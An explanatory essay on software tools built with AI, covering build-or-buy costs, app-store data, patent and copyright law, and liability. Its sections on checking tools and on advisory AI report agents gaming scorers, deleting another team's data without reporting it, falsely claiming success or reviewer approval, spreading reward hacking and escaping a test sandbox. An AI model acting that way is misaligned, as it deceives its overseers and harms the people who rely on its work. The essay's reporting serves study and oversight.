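Supporters of AI coding expect people who have never programmed to become toolmakers. a16z's *the most human technology ever made* describes an electrician in Kentucky with no computer science degree who used AI to build a program for calculating electrical loads. It sells for $12.99 and replaces a $500 service call. a16z is a venture-capital firm that invests in AI, so it has an interest in such stories. A few successes can't establish how common they are, but they do show that someone who knows a trade can now make a tool a programmer might never have thought of.

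Technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) argues in *AI, tools and transformation* that most people don't think in terms of tools. A good divorce lawyer thinks about cases and clients, not about what better legal software would do. Evans says that noticing a tool would help and working out what it should do have always been harder than writing the code. Many successful software companies came after half a dozen others that had misjudged the problem or the solution.

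The marketing writer Seth Godin makes a similar point in *Homo Habilis*. People who are productive with existing tools rarely think to make a new one, and doing so would require them to slow down, risk failure and take responsibility.

A company also has to get other people to use the tool. A new way to pay suppliers, in Evans's example, might affect hundreds of people in five departments, and one employee with a coding agent can't change how they all work. Evans expects small, improvised tools to spread, while companies keep buying dedicated software for tasks that are frequent, important and risky. AI might let a firm that hires ten graduates a year manage with a spreadsheet for longer before it switches to dedicated software, but a firm that hires 3,000 needs a system that everyone uses in the same way.

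Chatterji and colleagues give another reason why firms change slowly even if AI makes ideas abundant. A firm's work passes through many connected steps, so improving one step may only create a queue at the next. They expect the easiest gains near the end of the process, where fewer later steps can cause delays. Building a new process from scratch could bring larger gains, but it takes skilled people away from work that earns money now. New firms have no old process to replace, which may let them benefit from AI sooner.

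Some knowledge of what a tool should do isn't written down anywhere. Chatterji and colleagues retell a story about engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita who were designing a home bread machine in 1985. The dough baked unevenly, and comparing X-rays of the machine's dough with X-rays of a baker's didn't show them why. A software developer on the team then trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. An AI system with only the X-rays would have had the same trouble as the engineers.

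Evans's argument is strongest for large organisations and for the next few years. It is weaker if AI agents learn to notice the needs themselves, for example by watching an office's work and suggesting a program for a task people keep repeating. Evans partly accounts for this by pointing out that many problems are hidden inside other tasks, but he does not measure how often an AI system could find them.

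### Building or buying

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the costs a customer should compare before replacing bought software with a home-made tool. Writing the code is only one of them. The customer must also check the tool, move data and users over to it, host it, maintain it, and allow for the cost of failures. The following figures are invented, but they show how the answer can differ between two tools:

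| Cost over three years | Staff scheduling system | Tool for merging PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| **Buying, in total** | **$20,000** | **$1,800** |
| Writing the code with an agent | $1,000 | $50 |
| Checking it | $5,000 | $200 |
| Moving data and users | $2,000 | $50 |
| Hosting and maintenance | $10,800 | $600 |
| Expected cost of failures | $3,000 | $100 |
| **Building, in total** | **$21,800** | **$1,000** |

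The company should build the PDF tool but buy the scheduling system. Buying the scheduling system would make sense even if the agent's code were free, because the other costs of building it come to $20,800. For tools like the scheduling system, better AI will change the decision only if it also makes checking and maintenance cheaper.

Surveys suggest that some customers have started to build their own software. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32% of respondents reported that their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Cancelling a single $10 subscription would count as a skipped purchase, and nobody checked whether the replacements worked. Bought software's share of US investment grew over the period Malo and colleagues studied, so any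 losses to home-made tools are still too small to see in the totals.

### More software, but not much more use

New apps are the easiest product of cheap toolmaking to count. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect* reports, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower, that the number of new apps a year in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% to nearly 600,000 in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800 new apps, 84% more than a year earlier. These figures imply nearly 900,000 new apps in 2016, so the 2025 total was still well below the 2016 level, but the pace in early 2026 was slightly above it.

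AI is probably the main cause of the recent jump in app releases, but not the only one. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) reports a smaller rise for 2025, from 448,000 to 557,000, and attributes it partly to developers having learned to reach millions of users through TikTok and Instagram. This made a new app more worthwhile, whether or not they used AI to write it.

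Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that app releases doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose by 2%. If new apps kept the same share of all downloads, the average new app got about half as many downloads as before.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not increase. They also followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. With autonomous coding agents, AI increased commits (saved batches of code changes) by a total of 180%. MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Each release therefore involved more than twice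 as many commits as before.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and publishing it. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, which gives some support to their case for slow growth, at least while people remain in the process.

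Public download figures leave out much of the software that AI might make possible. A tool that a dentist's office makes for itself may be very useful to four people without any public downloads. Flat use of public apps is therefore good evidence against a flood of popular new products, but weak evidence about custom software. Measuring the effects of custom software would require asking organisations which tools they made, who still used them a year later, and how much time the tools saved.

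Private tools may also add less to what other people can build. Programmers used to post questions on Stack Overflow, a website where anyone could read the answers. Malo and colleagues report that new questions fell from a peak of 207,000 in March 2014 to 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, but the last part of it probably reflects programmers asking AI instead. An answer in a private chat helps one person, though the AI company may be able to learn from it. Cockburn and colleagues warned in 2019 that whoever holds the most data could gain a lasting advantage over rivals. The companies that run coding agents see a vast number of problems and solutions that nobody else can.

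## Who owns, checks and controls the tools that AI makes?

In the United States and Britain, nobody can hold a valid patent on something an AI system invented by itself, and American copyright doesn't cover code without a human author. The people who use AI-made tools usually have to check them and pay for any damage the tools cause. Controlling the systems that make the tools is harder, because companies gain by letting those systems act without waiting for approval.

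### Why an AI system can't be an inventor

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and an emergency light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. He said he had contributed nothing to either idea.

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) on the wording of the Patent Act alone. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. It also refers to inventors as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires them to swear to what they believe. Thaler argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the judges called this speculative.

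The UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) reached the same result under British law. Thaler also claimed the inventions because he owned the machine, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The judges rejected this argument because an invention is not a physical thing that can pass to the machine's owner like a calf.

Neither court decided whether AI inventions should be patentable, so legislators could still change the rule. Both courts accepted Thaler's statement that he had invented nothing, because the patent offices did not dispute it. Few companies that want a patent have reason to make that statement.

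The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) covers the more common case of a person who invents with AI's help. It classes AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment. The person is the inventor if they conceived the invention, which means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand" rather than just a general goal or research plan.

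Under its earlier guidance from February 2024, the USPTO judged a person's contribution to an AI-assisted invention by a test for dividing credit among several human inventors. It dropped that test for people who work alone with AI, because an AI system isn't a person and can't share the credit. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law hasn't changed and that the USPTO is only telling its examiners to be more flexible.

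### Copyright in code that AI wrote

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture that another of his AI systems made. American courts upheld the refusal to register it, and a district judge called human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright" (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. This left the rule in place, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in another case.

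The Court also passed up a chance to clarify the status of works that are substantially but not entirely AI-generated, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). Most AI-written code belongs in that group, because people usually plan, correct or extend it. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office said that prompts alone don't normally make someone an author. People can still hold copyright in the parts they wrote, or in a creative arrangement of the whole. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, copyright protection may therefore depend on how much the engineers shaped that code.

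### What can someone who supplies only the goal protect?

Suppose a baker tells an agent that loaves at the back of her oven keep burning and asks it to solve the problem. The agent designs a metal baffle to redirect the hot air and writes a program to vary the oven fan's speed. The baker has the baffle made and installs the program without changing either.

| Protection | With only a goal from the baker | What could improve her position |
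|---|---|---|
| Patent on the baffle | Probably invalid, because no person conceived it | Working out a specific new feature of the baffle herself |
| Copyright in the program | Probably none | Writing or creatively rearranging part of the code, which would protect that part |
| Trade secret | Possible for the program if it is valuable and she keeps it secret | Running the program on her own computer and not giving out copies |
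| Contract | Binds only customers who agree to it | Requiring every buyer to accept terms against copying |

The guidance allows inventors to use ideas that AI generates, but it still requires a person to conceive the invention. The baker has some support if she argues that she had a complete idea of the baffle once she had studied the agent's drawings, but understanding a finished solution is not the same as conceiving it.

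She could probably get a patent anyway, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. But if she sued a competitor, its lawyers could demand her conversation with the agent, which would expose the patent's weakness. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) warns that a patent naming the wrong inventors is invalid unless the owner can correct the list. The baker couldn't correct hers, because there would be no right person to add.

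Secrecy is therefore the best protection for many AI-made tools. It works for a program on a private server but not for a baffle that any buyer can measure. Thaler's argument about disclosure is somewhat persuasive here, since inventors can't build on designs that companies hide. But anyone may copy an unprotected tool once it is public, which helps it spread.

### Cheap to make, expensive to check

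Suppose a programmer used to spend eight hours writing a tool and two hours checking it. If the programmer now spends six minutes instructing an agent to write the tool and still spends two hours checking it, checking rises from 20% of the programmer's work to 95%. Checking may also take longer, because nobody in the office wrote the code or knows where it is likely to be weak.

The checker can't assume that an agent has honestly tried to do the job. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one test, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI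 and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) report results for more of the models:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

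The order at the top is uncertain because the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Google's models appear near both ends, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Tools still need to be checked when the cheating rate is low. Suppose a company has agents build 1,000 tools and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one, or 250 hours in total. At a cheating rate of 62.8%, the checker finds a cheat every 24 minutes on average. At 0.8%, the checker finds only eight, or about one every 31 hours. The company is much safer with the model that cheats less, but its checkers will be more tempted to stop looking.

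Cheating also happens outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In some cases, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

Asking the agent is not a reliable check either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A good result on visible tests is also not enough, as the held-out cases in AgentSWE showed.

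Agents working in groups can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated.

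The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that lets agents share their work should therefore remove rejected cheats from the record as well as marking them. Telling agents that passing the tests is enough may itself encourage cheating, so Vaid's rates probably don't apply to every workplace.

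### Who pays when a tool fails?

Suppose the office manager whose agent cleaned customer records worked at a medical clinic. The saved program merges entries that share a name, address and birth date. It merges the records of twins who were both listed as "D. Kim", and one of them receives a drug she is allergic to. Nobody at the clinic or the AI company can explain why the program did not account for twins.

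The United States has no general law on harm from AI, so the patient would rely mostly on state law. Her easiest claim would be against the clinic. She would have to show that it was careless, for example by running an unchecked program on medical records, but she wouldn't have to explain the code. The clinic couldn't simply blame the AI. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice.

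A claim against the AI company would be harder. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, but American courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product. That may be changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. Still, many states expect the injured person to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult if nobody understands the existing one. Courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the failure itself, but the patient would then have to rule out other causes, such as the clinic's habit of recording only initials.

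The clinic might try to recover its costs from the AI company, but software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes. If the cap were one year's fees, a clinic paying $2,400 a year could recover at most that amount of a $500,000 settlement. Current law thus gives users a strong reason to check their tools but gives AI companies much less reason to make them easy to check.

Members of Congress have proposed changes in both directions:

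- The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or a failure to warn.
- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish technical details.
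- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The proposals also concern AI systems, and a tool that AI makes may not be one. The program that merged the twins, for example, is ordinary code that an AI system wrote earlier, so a court might have to decide whether harm from the program counts as harm from the model.

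The European Union has done more to address failures that nobody can explain. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely.

### Should AI only give advice?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to get the benefits of very capable AI without letting it act. LessWrong's entry on "tool AI" gives his example of Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. A more powerful system could calculate the best plan, explain it and leave the decision to a person. The proposal concerns what a system may do, so it doesn't require agreement on what "agent" means.

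Yudkowsky replied that such a system would be about as difficult to specify and make safe. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a clever adviser might often recommend that the user give it the power to act, because it is one of the user's most useful resources. The user could refuse, but might not recognise the recommendation inside a complicated plan. One commenter asked instead how to stop people from adding a little more autonomy each time it seemed like a good idea.

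In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen expects competition to favor AI systems that act over those that advise. This is because systems that act don't have to wait for people, and they learn more by choosing which experiments to run and seeing the results.

As AI gets faster, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. An agent that takes 100 steps of five seconds each finishes in about eight minutes. If a person spends one minute approving each step, the job takes 108 minutes, or 13 times as long. RAND's simulations attribute extra economic growth to autonomy, and even a much smaller gain would strongly tempt people to remove human approval.

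Gwern's prediction has mostly held in software. Programmers first used AI to suggest the next few lines of code, then adopted agents that edit files and run commands. The gains from feedback in Tool-Genesis support the point about learning. Agents are less certain to prevail where mistakes are dangerous, because customers, insurers and regulators may insist on human approval.

The risks that worried Karnofsky have also appeared, on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation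 in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The July agents were taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often an office agent would do such things, but it does show that agents can sometimes get around the restrictions placed on them.

Toolmaking also weakens the distinction between advising and acting. An AI system that writes a program but never runs it is only advising, but if the user runs 10,000 lines of code without reading them, the system has in effect determined what happens. Karnofsky's proposal protects people only when they can understand the advice, and AI has made checking work harder relative to producing it.

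### Does owning the toolmaker bring power?

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how ownership of AI could concentrate wealth and political influence. If the best systems remain very expensive to build, a few companies could supply much of the world's mental work, since a single model can do many jobs in every country. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals would give these companies money and exempt them from rules on land, energy and data. The companies could then expand into other industries, and could punish a government or competitor by cutting off its access to their systems, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

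Carvalho also warns of a danger to workers. Rich and powerful people have always depended on others to work and fight for them, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. He argues that Western countries built their welfare states largely out of fear of revolution. If machines could do all the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or pensions.

This is deliberately a worst case. It assumes human-level AI, and the loss of bargaining power also depends on capable robots. Carvalho gives no probability for it, and many of its steps could fail. For instance, people who lose their jobs can still vote, and governments can tax AI companies or break them up.

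The main counterargument is that competition reduces these risks, and Carvalho accepts much of it. He writes that the risks would shrink if advanced AI turned out to be cheap, and that this became more likely when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer can't cut off customers who already have a copy. Competition also limits what leading companies can charge. Weak legal protection for AI-made tools may help too, since rivals can copy any tool whose design is public.

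Users of open models still depend on the few companies that make chips, and they may have to check the results more carefully. All four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test did worse than the best closed ones. Eastmoney reports that attacks using instructions hidden in ordinary-looking content succeeded 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

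Competition between AI companies would not restore workers' bargaining power either. Carvalho notes that how easily rivals can catch up affects only how concentrated the AI industry is. If cheap AI could replace a worker, that worker would be no better off with a hundred companies selling it than with one.

### Do people lose skills when AI builds for them?

Carvalho also suggests that if people have to compete with AI, they may stop investing in skills and eventually become less productive than they are now. He offers no data for this, but a few studies have tested parts of the idea.

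In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. The half who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who just had it write the code.

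The experiment measured learning in a single session, so it shows that people can fail to gain a skill, but it didn't test whether they lose one they already have. A study of experienced doctors by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) offers some evidence of such a loss. After four Polish clinics introduced AI that helps to spot growths during colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers compared the periods before and after the AI was introduced rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the decline.

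These results are much less severe than the collapse Carvalho describes, and losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Few programmers can write machine code, but they seldom need to, because compilers rarely make mistakes. AI-made tools are much less reliable, so an office that uses them still needs someone who can find their errors. Programmers who let AI write their code may be slow to develop that ability.
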